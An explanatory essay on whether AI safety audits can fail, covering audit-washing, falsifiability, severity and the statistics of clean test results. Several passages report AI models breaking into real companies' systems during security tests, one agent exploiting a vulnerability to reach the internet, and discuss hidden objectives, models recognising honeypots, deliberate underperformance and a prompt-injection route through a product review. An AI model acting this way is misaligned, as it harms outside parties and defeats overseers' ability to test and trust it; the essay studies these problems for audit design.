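# Whether an AI safety audit can fail, and audits that serve as badges

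## Audits, certificates and badges

In an AI safety audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated claim or standard and reports a verdict. Most people who rely on the verdict cannot repeat the examination. For example, a firm might sell a customer-service chatbot to online shops and describe it on its website as "independently audited as safe". A shop considering the chatbot would want to know whether it will give one customer's address to another, promise refunds the shop never offered, or encourage a distressed person to do something dangerous. The audit helps answer those questions only if a chatbot that did such things would probably have failed it; otherwise, the shop learns only that the firm hired an auditor.

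People use "falsifying an audit" to mean either refuting its conclusion, as when someone gets a chatbot that was judged safe to reveal an address, or faking its records, as when an auditor writes up tests that nobody ran. Whether an audit can fail is a question about refutation, but faking is relevant because a faked audit cannot fail, whatever the system does.

Definitions of "audit" vary in strictness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition from Birhane and colleagues, in which an audit is an independent assessment that evaluates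 an identified target against "articulated expectations" and aims at accountability. The stricter definition is useful because an audit can lack the expectations, the evaluation or the accountability and still look like an audit from outside.

A certificate is a document or mark stating that a system or organisation met a standard. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, which defines certification as a "third party attestation". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of vendors who regularly undergo audits to earn the fair trade label. A certificate lets its holder show the result of an audit to people who weren't there.

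A badge is a mark of approval that an unsafe applicant would get about as easily as a safe one. Buyers can't tell a badge from an informative certificate by looking at the logo. The same mark can be both, depending on what the buyer wants to know. For example, a certificate stating that the chatbot firm has a written procedure for handling complaints may be good evidence that the procedure exists, but only a badge to a buyer who wants to know about leaked addresses.

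### Where the worry comes from

The suspicion that audits reassure people without finding much out is older than AI auditing. Its best-known statement is in *The Audit Society*, by Michael Power (1997), an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE). Power described what he called an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as auditors began to examine hospitals, teaching, environmental performance and technology as well as company accounts. He argued that people now expected more from audits than audits could deliver. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects the idea that the ritual of checking can reassure people whether or not it would have caught anything. According to an LSE summary, auditing had grown from a neutral way of gathering and presenting evidence into a form of governance and control. *Addressing the regulatory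 gap* (2024) cites a similar idea from writers on financial audits, who use the term "decoupling" for an audit process that has become ceremonial and rote.

Power's *The Audit Society* offers a sociological thesis about why institutions want audits, and it can't settle whether a particular audit was any good. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power was still answering the book's critics, with a model of how an audit trail shapes the organisation that keeps it.

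Audit-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing, means using an inadequate audit of an algorithm to claim credit for safety or compliance. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned that AI auditing would become audit-washing unless people defined audits much more precisely. In the version published by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, they listed four questions to answer: who carries out the audit, and with what independence and access to data; what they examine, and at what point in the system's life; why they examine it, meaning for the sake of which law or norm; and how they examine it, meaning by what methods and against what standard.

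The chatbot firm's slogan is vague on these points. It describes the auditor with a single adverb, which doesn't reveal who paid for the audit. It doesn't specify whether the auditor examined the language model in a laboratory or the finished product connected to a shop's customer database. The word "safe" is its only indication of both the audit's purpose and the standard applied.

### How an audit loses the ability to fail

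Vagueness alone is often enough to protect a safety claim from being contradicted. Suppose a firm says its chatbot is safe, and the chatbot then gives a customer dangerous advice about mixing two cleaning products. The firm can reply that "safe" referred to abusive language, or to data protection, or to the great majority of conversations. By contrast, a single transcript could contradict the claim that no customer, whatever they type, can get the chatbot to reveal another customer's address. A claim is falsifiable, in the sense the philosopher Karl Popper made famous, if some possible observation, named in advance, would contradict it.

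Jin and colleagues found audits with vague criteria in forensic DNA analysis, where people go to prison on the results. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to a particular person, and each laboratory must test the software before using it in casework. ASB 018, a standard from 2020, sets out what these tests must cover. Jin and colleagues treated the tests as audits and read the five reports they could find in a public repository, over 280 pages, all about a program called STRmix. On a permissive reading of the standard, all five complied. But the standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, which they can do without committing to any particular level of it. The laboratories wrote that they expected results for true contributors to be "high" and repeated runs to stay "close". The Maryland State Police laboratory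 observed false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software performed "as expected". It had never stated what it expected, so it is hard to say what rate would have counted against the software.

Even a precise claim doesn't help if almost any system would pass the test. An auditor who asks the chatbot two hundred polite questions about delivery times will pass good and bad chatbots alike, so the false-pass rate (the probability of passing a system that has the flaw) is close to one. The DNA audits also had this weakness. All five measured accuracy only on single-person samples, which are among the kinds least likely to give the software trouble. The reports from Maryland and Palm Beach describe giving the software the true number of people in each mixture, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate. Analysts often get this number wrong. In a 2021 audit by New York City's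 laboratory, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples.

Outsiders may not be able to tell that a test was too lenient. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examine audits that check whether a safety benchmark measures what it is supposed to. They argue that the conclusions can be artifacts of implementation details that don't appear in the published numbers. They applied a six-point check to their own audit results for five benchmarks and two models, and none qualified as confirmatory. They stress that this is a small case study. They recommend that an auditor in this position withhold the verdict, and a report that is allowed to be inconclusive is at least harder to mistake for a pass.

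If the auditor catches the chatbot giving out addresses, and the contract lets the firm keep the report to itself, the firm can shelve the report and hire another auditor. Buyers see only passes, so a pass on the website doesn't rule out any number of undisclosed fails. HireVue, which sells AI for assessing job applicants, hired the writer Cathy O'Neil's firm to audit its product. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) recounts that the audit covered a narrow use and that HireVue presented it as clearing the company more broadly. Goodman and Trehu add that anyone who wanted to read the audit report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement first.

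Publication isn't sufficient either. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and in their scathing 89-page report of July 2020, the auditors called the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. The chief operating officer replied that Facebook would not make every change the auditors called for. Goodman and Trehu put "failed" in quotation marks when they describe this audit, since nothing obliged the company to act on the result. None of the five DNA audits found an observed error unacceptable or used the errors to restrict the kinds of sample on which the laboratory would use the software, although setting such limits was, on the researchers' reading of the standard, the purpose of the exercise.

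The DNA study calls for some caution. The permissive reading was the researchers' own, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Three of the reports predate the standard. Two of the five authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases that depend on this sort of evidence. The study covers only five of perhaps a hundred existing reports, so it can show what a loose standard lets through but not how often that happens.

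An audit can find that an AI system fails. In March 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that six of nine algorithms used by Dutch government agencies had failed its audit. The court assessed them against a framework it had published the year before, which covered governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. It was also a public body auditing the public sector, with access that a private auditor of a private chatbot might not get.

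### Searching for the failure

The Dutch auditors worked from documents, interviews and observation. In an adversarial audit, the auditor instead tries to make the system fail. With the chatbot, the auditor poses as a customer who has lost a password, then as the customer's impatient husband, then as a technician from the chatbot firm, changing the story each time based on what almost worked.

An audit can combine document review with adversarial testing. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework for internal audits that includes both. Auditors review the collected documentation and judge how likely the system is to break its declared principles. They also attack the system, starting from a ranked list of ways it might fail. For a smile detector, they might construct images designed to confuse it.

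*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that a single failure is enough to show that a system isn't robust, but passing a targeted set of tests doesn't show that it is. How much a clean result shows therefore depends on how good the search was. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compared people probing AI systems with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the average share of an auditor's attempts that exposed a problem rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. More effort explains little of this increase, because the total number of attempts rose only from 248 to 310. Auditors with the assistant also tried a wider range of strategies, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. If the unassisted auditors had reported a nearly clean chatbot, that would have been partly because they hadn't thought of enough ways to test it.

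Audits differ in how the auditor works, such as by checking documents or attacking the system, and in whether they examine process or outcome. Equating document checks with badges and attacks with real audits confuses these two distinctions. A process audit checks whether the firm followed the right procedures, including whether somebody reviewed the training data, whether complaints were logged, and who signed off on the release. An outcome audit checks whether the chatbot behaves as it should. Goodman and Trehu report that British regulators use a finer scheme, with governance audits for procedures, empirical audits for inputs and outputs, and technical audits for the underlying code and data.

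A process audit can be adversarial, for instance when the auditor picks ten complaints at random and demands to see what happened to each. It can also fail, since much of what the Dutch court examined was process. But people can read too much into a pass. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated privacy to obtain outside assessments of their privacy programmes. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, and the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, whom Goodman and Trehu cite, found that success in them had little to do with successful privacy practices. Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance during a period when several court rulings on its services went against it. Similarly, on one reading quoted by Goodman and Trehu, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires auditors to verify that a large platform carried out a risk assessment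 and that its countermeasures fit its own findings, so a platform that overlooked a risk entirely could pass.

### The case for badges

Weak audits have defenders, and some of their arguments are right. Their first argument is about cost. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits of the leading AI developers, and warn against letting them become a "checkbox exercise", but they accept that higher levels of assurance cost more and that some of those costs are permanent. Goodman and Trehu worry that auditing could make it harder for new and small firms to compete. A small company with one chatbot may be able to afford a questionnaire and a day of interviews, and without them it may realistically get no outside check.

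*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents audits as a way to narrow the gap between what sellers and buyers know. This is a good argument for certificates in general, but it fails for badges almost by definition. If careless firms can get the mark as easily as careful ones, buyers learn nothing from seeing it.

Applying for a badge can change the applicant. The chatbot firm has to name a person responsible for complaints and write down what happens when the chatbot leaks something, and it may have done neither before. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms which anticipate an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, concluded that auditing does not inherently undermine the values of the organisations it enters, and may enhance them. These are arguments, and nobody in this exchange offers a measurement.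 The opposite effect is also plausible. Goodman and Trehu fear that firms will do no more than the audited standard requires, and will avoid looking for problems internally in case the findings hurt them in the next audit.

Certifiers could most fairly argue that they never offered a process certificate as proof of safety, only as confirmation that certain procedures existed on a certain date. This seems correct, and it moves the blame from the certificate to the wording on the website. If the chatbot firm had written "an outside auditor confirmed that we log complaints and review them every month", the certificate would have supported the whole claim, and the shop would have known that it still had to find out about the addresses.

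## Which safety claims can be refuted

A company might claim that no customer can get its chatbot to reveal another customer's address. One leaked address would refute this claim, but a million conversations without a leak wouldn't verify it, because the next customer may try something new. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was responding to logical empiricists such as Rudolf Carnap and Moritz Schlick, who proposed to separate science from non-science by asking whether observations could verify a statement. Observations can't verify laws of nature, which cover cases that nobody has observed. Popper required only that an observation could contradict the statement, so "all swans are white" meets his criterion because somebody might see a black swan.

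A claim can meet the criterion and still be false. Later observations contradicted the "plum-pudding" model of the atom, an example in Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, but it would be harsh to call the model unscientific. Popper objected to theories that their adherents could fit to any observation, and he counted Marxist theory and Freudian analysis among them. Herley and van Oorschot also discuss the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Every Scotsman who goes without sugar seems to confirm it, and a Scotsman who takes sugar can't refute it, because nobody has said what "true" means. The chatbot firm's word "safe" has the same defect. The vaguer the word, the more conversations seem to confirm the claim, so a firm that wants confirmation has a reason to stay vague.

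People can disagree about whether a claim is falsifiable. Popper himself once wrote that Darwinism wasn't a testable theory, and later took it back.

### Sufficient and necessary safeguards

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applies Popper's asymmetry to computer security and shows that we can never confirm that a system is secure, which is awkward for anyone who recommends safeguards. He divides all systems into those that will avoid a bad outcome, such as a break-in, and those that won't. A break-in shows that a system belongs to the second group. But no observation can place a system in the first group, because "will avoid a break-in" refers to a future with no end date. Even if nobody has guessed a six-character password yet, somebody may guess it tomorrow.

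Someone who says that a protective measure is *sufficient* for security claims that every system with the measure is secure. We can refute this with one system that has the measure and suffers a break-in, and such systems turn up all the time. If they say instead that the measure is *necessary*, they claim that every secure system has it. To refute that, we'd need a secure system without the measure, but we can't confirm that any system is secure, so no possible observation refutes the claim.

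People easily slide from claiming that a security measure is sufficient to claiming that it is necessary, because the same evidence seems to support both. If accounts with long passwords have stayed intact, that is equally consistent with long passwords being sufficient and with their being necessary. Herley writes that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the advice that passwords must be longer, since his luck might have been about to run out.

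Security measures therefore accumulate, because people can cite a newly discovered attack to add one, but no observation can show that one is unnecessary. For example, using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a break-in at one site from spreading to another, and people then treat it as necessary for every account. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts, each with its own random 40-bit password, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. Nobody can rank the measures by importance either, since each rests on its own untested assumptions. In a survey Herley cites, 231 security experts varied greatly in how much weight they gave to different pieces of advice.

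A certifier may claim both that passing its audit is sufficient for safety and that it is necessary, but a chatbot's record can refute only the claim of sufficiency. A single leak from a certified chatbot refutes "every chatbot that passed this audit is safe." If an uncertified chatbot runs for ten years without a leak, the certifier can still defend "no chatbot is safe without this certificate" by replying that the chatbot's owner has been lucky.

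Certifiers can retreat to the weaker claim that a certificate *improves* safety, but Herley finds that this is often no easier to refute. Suppose certified and uncertified chatbots leak equally often. The certifier could say that the safeguards are like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks, or that attackers haven't yet needed the route that the certificate closes. It could also say that the attack is too rare to show up in the comparison, which might be true. Herley estimates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison would have to follow millions of users for several years.

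Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A certifier could say that, among shops with more than 10,000 customers, certified chatbots will leak fewer addresses per million conversations in 2027 than uncertified ones. If the rates are the same, the certifier was wrong. Even the claim that certification is necessary for safety can be refuted if it has an end date. If "safe" means "leaks no address during 2027", one uncertified chatbot that gets through the year without a leak refutes the claim. Somebody has to notice the leaks, however. Herley assumes that we recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but a customer whose address went to a stranger may never hear about it.

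### Design goals and formal proofs

An auditor might try to avoid the problem by replacing "safe" with a list of design goals: the chatbot asks for a password before discussing an order, refuses requests for other people's records, and logs every refusal. An auditor can observe whether a chatbot meets these goals. Herley agrees that this is progress, but it remains an open question whether the goals protect anyone. An attacker could hide an instruction in a product review that the chatbot reads, and obtain a customer's address even though the chatbot meets every goal on the list. That would refute the claim that the goals are sufficient, but nothing could refute the claim that each of them is necessary. If the firm responds by adding a fourth goal, it concedes that its real aim was something other than meeting the list.

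Even a mathematical proof of security rests on assumptions about the attacker, and some of these can't be refuted. Herley distinguishes assumptions about what attackers *cannot* do from assumptions about what they *can* do. If a proof assumes that attackers can't carry out a certain computation in any realistic time, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But if it wrongly assumes that they can get hold of the file in which a company stores its scrambled passwords, nothing will reveal the mistake, and the company will keep paying to defend against a theft that nobody could commit. A proof can therefore show that a method is sufficient, given its assumptions, which is often all that anyone needs, but proving a method necessary requires an assumption that no observation could correct.

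The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how a proof can hold while the security it was meant to guarantee fails. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts that the kernel's developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and showed that it kept information confidential according to a stated policy. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in how long the processor took to do its work. The proof was still valid, but it didn't cover timing because the developers hadn't known it needed to.

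Böhme nevertheless disagrees with Herley and van Oorschot about how much this should discourage us. All three accept that a proof about a model of a system guarantees nothing about the system itself. Böhme argues that the gap between model and system can shrink if people treat each successful attack as a counterexample. His method is to protect a system with some technique, look for an attack that still succeeds, repair both the system and the technique so that the technique would catch the most general version of that attack, and repeat. If a tester gets an address out of the chatbot by posing as a technician, the firm could block messages from people who say they are technicians. Under Böhme's method, the firm would work out why the impersonation succeeded and defend against impersonation in general. He also recommends paying outsiders for the flaws they find. If a firm publicly offers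 $50,000 for a leak and nobody claims it, its customers have some evidence of how hard a leak is to find.

This seems right, but Böhme supports it with cases and an argument and doesn't measure whether systems improved in this way suffer fewer break-ins. It also leaves Herley's ratchet in place, because a counterexample can show where a protection was missing but not where one was unnecessary.

### Rewriting the chatbot firm's claim

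Making the claim "independently audited as safe" refutable takes several steps, each of which removes a reply the firm could otherwise make.

A shop that claims its chatbot is safe can start to make that claim refutable by naming a harm the chatbot will not cause, such as revealing one customer's address to another person. A leaked address would then count against the claim, but dangerous advice about cleaning products would not. The shop could still excuse a leak by saying that the attacker had stolen an employee's password and that no chatbot could withstand that. The claim therefore also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In this example, the attacker wants an address, knows the victim's name and email, can type into the shop's public chat window, and has no staff account.

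The next dispute would be about effort. If a tester succeeds after six weeks, the firm will say that no real thief would bother. Sellers of security do the opposite and warn about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which Herley gives as an example of a condition so elastic that nobody can show it was ever met. Specifying the effort in the claim, say 40 hours of trying, settles both problems. It also determines how much effort the audit needs, since one afternoon of trying doesn't test a 40-hour claim.

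A language model can give different answers to the same message, so a trick that fails 500 times may work on the next attempt. A promise that no attacker will ever succeed is probably false, and a firm that knows this will be tempted to return to a vague claim. It would be more honest to claim a maximum failure rate, for example that at most 1 in 100 such attackers succeeds. A single leak would not refute this claim, so the firm has to say beforehand how many successes would. Suppose the auditor hires 20 testers who each spend 40 hours, and the firm agrees to withdraw the claim if two or more of them get an address. If the true rate were 1 in 100 and the testers worked independently, two or more would succeed by chance less than 2% of the time.

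Finally, the claim needs a version and a period, since the firm may replace the underlying model next month. The whole thing now reads:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, version 4.2 of the chatbot will reveal a customer's address to at most 1 in 100 people who try to get it. This claim covers people who use only the public chat window, know the customer's name and email, and spend up to 40 hours trying. We will withdraw the claim if two or more of our auditor's 20 testers succeed.

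A precise claim is harder to advertise than "safe" and covers much less. This one doesn't address refunds or distressed customers, so the firm would need a separate claim for each. The firm could also write the threat model to exclude the one attack it knows will work, which would make the claim falsifiable but of little use. A shop still has to check that the attackers in the claim resemble the ones it expects.

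### Blaming the test

Even a precise claim can't be tested on its own, because a prediction about what a test will show also assumes that the equipment works and that the test measures what the tester thinks it measures. If the prediction fails, the claim or either assumption could be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Herley and van Oorschot illustrate it with a rabbit fossil in Precambrian rock, which people often name as the discovery that would refute evolution. Anyone who found one would also have to consider whether geologists had misdated the rock. Likewise, if a tester gets an address out of the chatbot, the firm may answer, sometimes correctly, that the tester was logged in as staff by mistake or that the address was dummy data.

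Meta gave an answer of this kind in August 2026, after its Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the independent testing company it used, had inadvertently given the model internet access. Irregular said this was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had neither escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) nor done anything sophisticated.

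The incident tested two claims. The first was that the test environment kept the model away from real systems, and Meta concedes in its explanation that this was false. The second is that the model attacks only what its testers have told it to attack. The misconfiguration explains how the model could reach another company, but not why it broke in. Meta would need to explain that separately, for example by saying that the model mistook the company for part of the exercise. Anthropic gave that explanation for its own models. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that testers had told Anthropic's models they were working in a simulated environment cut off from the internet. In one of OpenAI's tests with Irregular, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

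A true explanation has checkable consequences beyond the failure it explains, which an excuse usually lacks. The test's configuration files and the instructions given to the model should show the open connection, and should date from before the break-in. The same fault should have left traces in other tests, and a developer who believes the explanation will look for them, as Anthropic did when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified break-ins at three organisations. The explanation also implies that the model will leave a target alone if it can tell that the target is real. Testers could check this in a properly sealed copy of the environment, with clear signs that one of the targets belongs to a real company outside the exercise. Leaving that target alone would support the explanation of an honest mistake, while attacking it would cast serious doubt on that explanation.

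If a faulty setup invalidates a failed test, it may also invalidate the tests that the model passed in that setup. A developer who throws out the failure but keeps the passes, without checking which ones the fault affected, is making excuses.

The evidence reported in August makes the misconfiguration quite credible. Models from three developers reached real systems during tests with the same company, Irregular, which was admitting a problem of its own. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* contrasts these cases with OpenAI's more serious one, in which an agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to get onto the internet, so a tester's misconfiguration could not explain its access. Meta's statement is less clear about why Muse Spark went on to attack a real company. Meta promised a full retrospective, which should include the files and instructions.

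A rule that people must abandon a claim at the first failed test would be too strict. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued this against simple versions of Popper's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought these versions made too much of the history of science look irrational, since scientists have often kept hypotheses that they would count as refuted. Lakatos looked at how a theory changes over a series of setbacks. He called the changes progressive if they lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate the latest setback.

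Suppose the chatbot leaks an address to someone writing in Welsh. The firm could amend its claim to "no leaks in English", and later to "no leaks in English, except in role-play". Each amendment fits the evidence, but the claim covers less each time a test finds another leak. The firm could instead explain the leak by saying that its address filter was trained only on English text. In that case Polish should cause leaks too, English role-play shouldn't, and training the filter on more languages should stop leaks even in languages left out of the training. Tests could show any of these predictions to be false. Narrowing a claim isn't dishonest in itself, and the narrow version may be enough for a shop with only English-speaking customers. But it is misleading to narrow the claim in the audit report and leave the original on the website.

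### Properties that leave no trace in behaviour

Some of the properties that governments now ask about may not be visible in a transcript the way a leaked address is. A model has a hidden objective if it pursues some goal when it can and conceals this from the people examining it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, can't show that a model has no such objective.

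If a model with a hidden objective behaves exactly like a model without one whenever it might be under examination, an auditor will get the same results from testing either. The auditor can't use those results to determine which model was tested, and running more tests wouldn't help.

"This model has no hidden objective" is still a falsifiable claim, since the second model might someday reveal its objective by mistake. But the test is weak because good and bad models alike would pass it, just as they would pass the two hundred polite questions about delivery times. It lacks what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity.

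Seth and Sankarapu restrict the argument to claims of this kind. They hold that behavioural evidence is often adequate for bounded claims, such as limits on demographic bias, robustness to specified inputs, or the presence of a capability. Their favourite example is AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, which mostly sticks to properties that outsiders can measure from outputs. The rewritten claim about addresses belongs in this group, because the harm is the output itself. They put California's SB-53 at the other end. This 2025 law requires developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risks. They read it as presupposing that developers can show the absence of things like hidden objectives, while accepting the developers' own reports as evidence. They reach similar verdicts on many of the 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks they list, although they checked only four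 against the original legal texts and acknowledge that some ratings depend on judgement.

The argument holds for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Such concealment is at least possible for flaws planted on purpose. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no efficient test of its outputs will detect. But the argument doesn't establish that any actual model with a hidden objective conceals it this well. A long enough test could catch a model that slips once in a thousand conversations. The "cannot" in the title is therefore stronger than the argument supports for real models. How well they conceal things is a question for experiments, and until it is answered, an auditor who sees only good behaviour has to guess how well the model could fake it. Seth and Sankarapu leave room for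 such evidence. They say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that looks inside the model by combining three methods. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. The second, activation patching, replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The third compares the model before and after its safety training. An independent body would set minimum thresholds beforehand, and the verifier would publish the result whatever it was.

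They concede that these methods are immature. A probe can give the same reading every time without finding the part of the model that matters, and a developer could train a model to score well on the probe. The result would be a new badge in place of the old one, which they call the strongest objection to their proposal. They answer that three methods in agreement deserve more trust than one. That is true to the extent that the methods fail independently, and agreement would be less reassuring if all three depended on code from the developer, as the proposal partly allows. They think that probes and smaller-scale patching could run securely today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching on models with more than 405 billion is still an aspiration. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask for narrower claims rather than accept weaker evidence for the same ones.

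Behaviour is also a poor guide to what a model *can't* do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluations put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Breaking into a test server once shows that a model can do it, but a hundred failures don't show that it can't, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. In initial tests on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When another team gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

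This complicates Seth and Sankarapu's view that behavioural tests can often establish bounded claims, including narrow limits on capability. The bounded claim "GPT-4 Turbo exploits at most 5% of these flaws" was off by a factor of twenty, though "GPT-4 Turbo exploits about 5% of these flaws with this particular set of tools" would not have been refuted. So the bound has to include the tools and methods the testers used, and a shop or a government has to ask whether attackers will have better ones.

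Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle rule out misuse by people, but only if they meet the demanding condition of being better than attackers at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model. Evaluators can gain an edge by working with a version that has had no safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They lose that edge if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because attackers can then do the same. Even meeting this condition doesn't help much when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human managed to draw out, or underperform on purpose. Testers sometimes set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model could apparently misbehave without detection. Misbehaviour in a honeypot shows that something is wrong, but good behaviour doesn't rule out a problem,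 because the model may have recognised the trap.

Failed attempts to find a capability can still be evidence, even though the jump from 5% to 100% shows that one evaluation was badly wrong. If several skilled teams had tried for a year and got no further than 5%, most people would reasonably have been more confident in that limit. Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failure to find a capability isn't strong evidence *on its own*.

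### Support without refutation

A Bayesian would say that Popper's criterion is too demanding. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities, so evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. An observation supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Herley's fifteen years with a short password don't refute the claim that long passwords are necessary. But if a million people had used short passwords for fifteen years at sites that attackers were known to target, and none had suffered a break-in, it would be unreasonable to keep insisting that long passwords are necessary. Evidence can therefore justify dropping a security measure by making it implausible that the measure is needed. Herley comes close to accepting this when he asks for comparisons of outcomes, and when he calls probabilistic approaches very useful in practice, provided that they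 assume realistic limits on what attackers know and can spend.

Herley and van Oorschot report that Popper refused to say we could even "tentatively accept" a theory that had withstood severe tests, and that many later philosophers and scientists found this unsatisfactory. An auditor can't follow Popper here, because the shop has to decide whether to install the chatbot.

On the Bayesian view, the firm must still name some observations that its safety claim makes unlikely, though it no longer has to name one that would refute the claim outright. If a model with a perfectly hidden objective and a model with no hidden objective are equally likely to produce a given record, the record shouldn't change anybody's mind about which of them produced it. And if nobody has said what "safe" means, nobody can say how probable a leaked address would be if the chatbot were safe.

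## How much a passed test proves

A pass is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. Deborah Mayo's concept of severity makes this precise. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well. That probability is the severity with which the claim passed. The two hundred polite questions about delivery times can meet the first condition but not the second.

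### What 300 clean conversations show

Suppose an auditor holds 300 test conversations with the chatbot, and it doesn't leak an address in any of them. Assume for now that these are a random sample of the conversations it will have with customers, and that they are independent of each other. If the chatbot leaks in a fraction p of conversations, each conversation has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, and all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

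(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 conversations, p is 0.99%. When p is small, it can be approximated as 3/n. This works because (1 − p)^n is then close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np must be about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is useful in drug trials where no patient has had a particular side effect.

If a chatbot leaks no addresses in 300 test conversations, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is about 1%. If it has 10 million similar conversations a day, the pass is compatible with up to about 100,000 leaks a day. The true number may well be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish those possibilities very well. A chatbot that leaks in 0.1% of conversations would leak 10,000 addresses a day and still have a 74% chance of passing (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74).

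The severity of the test therefore depends on the claim. The table shows this for several claims about the leak rate.

| Claim | Chance that 300 conversations would expose a chatbot at the limit | Clean conversations needed for a 95% chance | Leaks a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in less than 1% of conversations | 95% | 300 | 100,000 |
| Less than 0.5% | 78% | 600 | 50,000 |
| Less than 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
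| Less than 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Less than 0.0001% | 0.03% | 3 million | 10 |

Mayo recommends that people who report a test also name at least one claim that the data don't support. Here the auditor could write that the result supports a leak rate below 1% but not below 0.1%.

The auditor should also publish the number of leaks. Suppose the audit allows up to two leaks in 300 conversations. A chatbot with no leaks and a chatbot with two get the same certificate, but the evidence for the first is stronger. If the true leak rate were 1%, the auditor would see at least one leak 95% of the time, but three or more only 58% of the time. The claim that the leak rate is below 1% has passed with a severity of 95% for the first chatbot and 58% for the second.

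### From a pass to a probability

A shop thinking of installing the chatbot would like to know how probable it is that the chatbot is safe. Mayo's severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and she deliberately doesn't say how probable the claim is. Popper likewise thought we should ask what trials a hypothesis has withstood instead of how probable it is.

Popper called a theory that had passed severe tests "corroborated", but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought corroboration gave us no evidence that the theory was true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration then concerns only past performance and gives us no reason to rely on the theory's predictions. Mayo also disagrees with Popper and counts a severe pass as evidence for the claim. Mayo (2006) argues that Popper had no way to show that a test was severe, because he restricted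 himself to deductive logic and would have needed error probabilities, like the ones in the table.

Bayesians do offer the shop a probability, but the shop has to supply one first. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, give the standard formula, which for an audit becomes:

odds of "safe" after a pass = odds of "safe" before × (pass rate of safe systems ÷ pass rate of unsafe systems)

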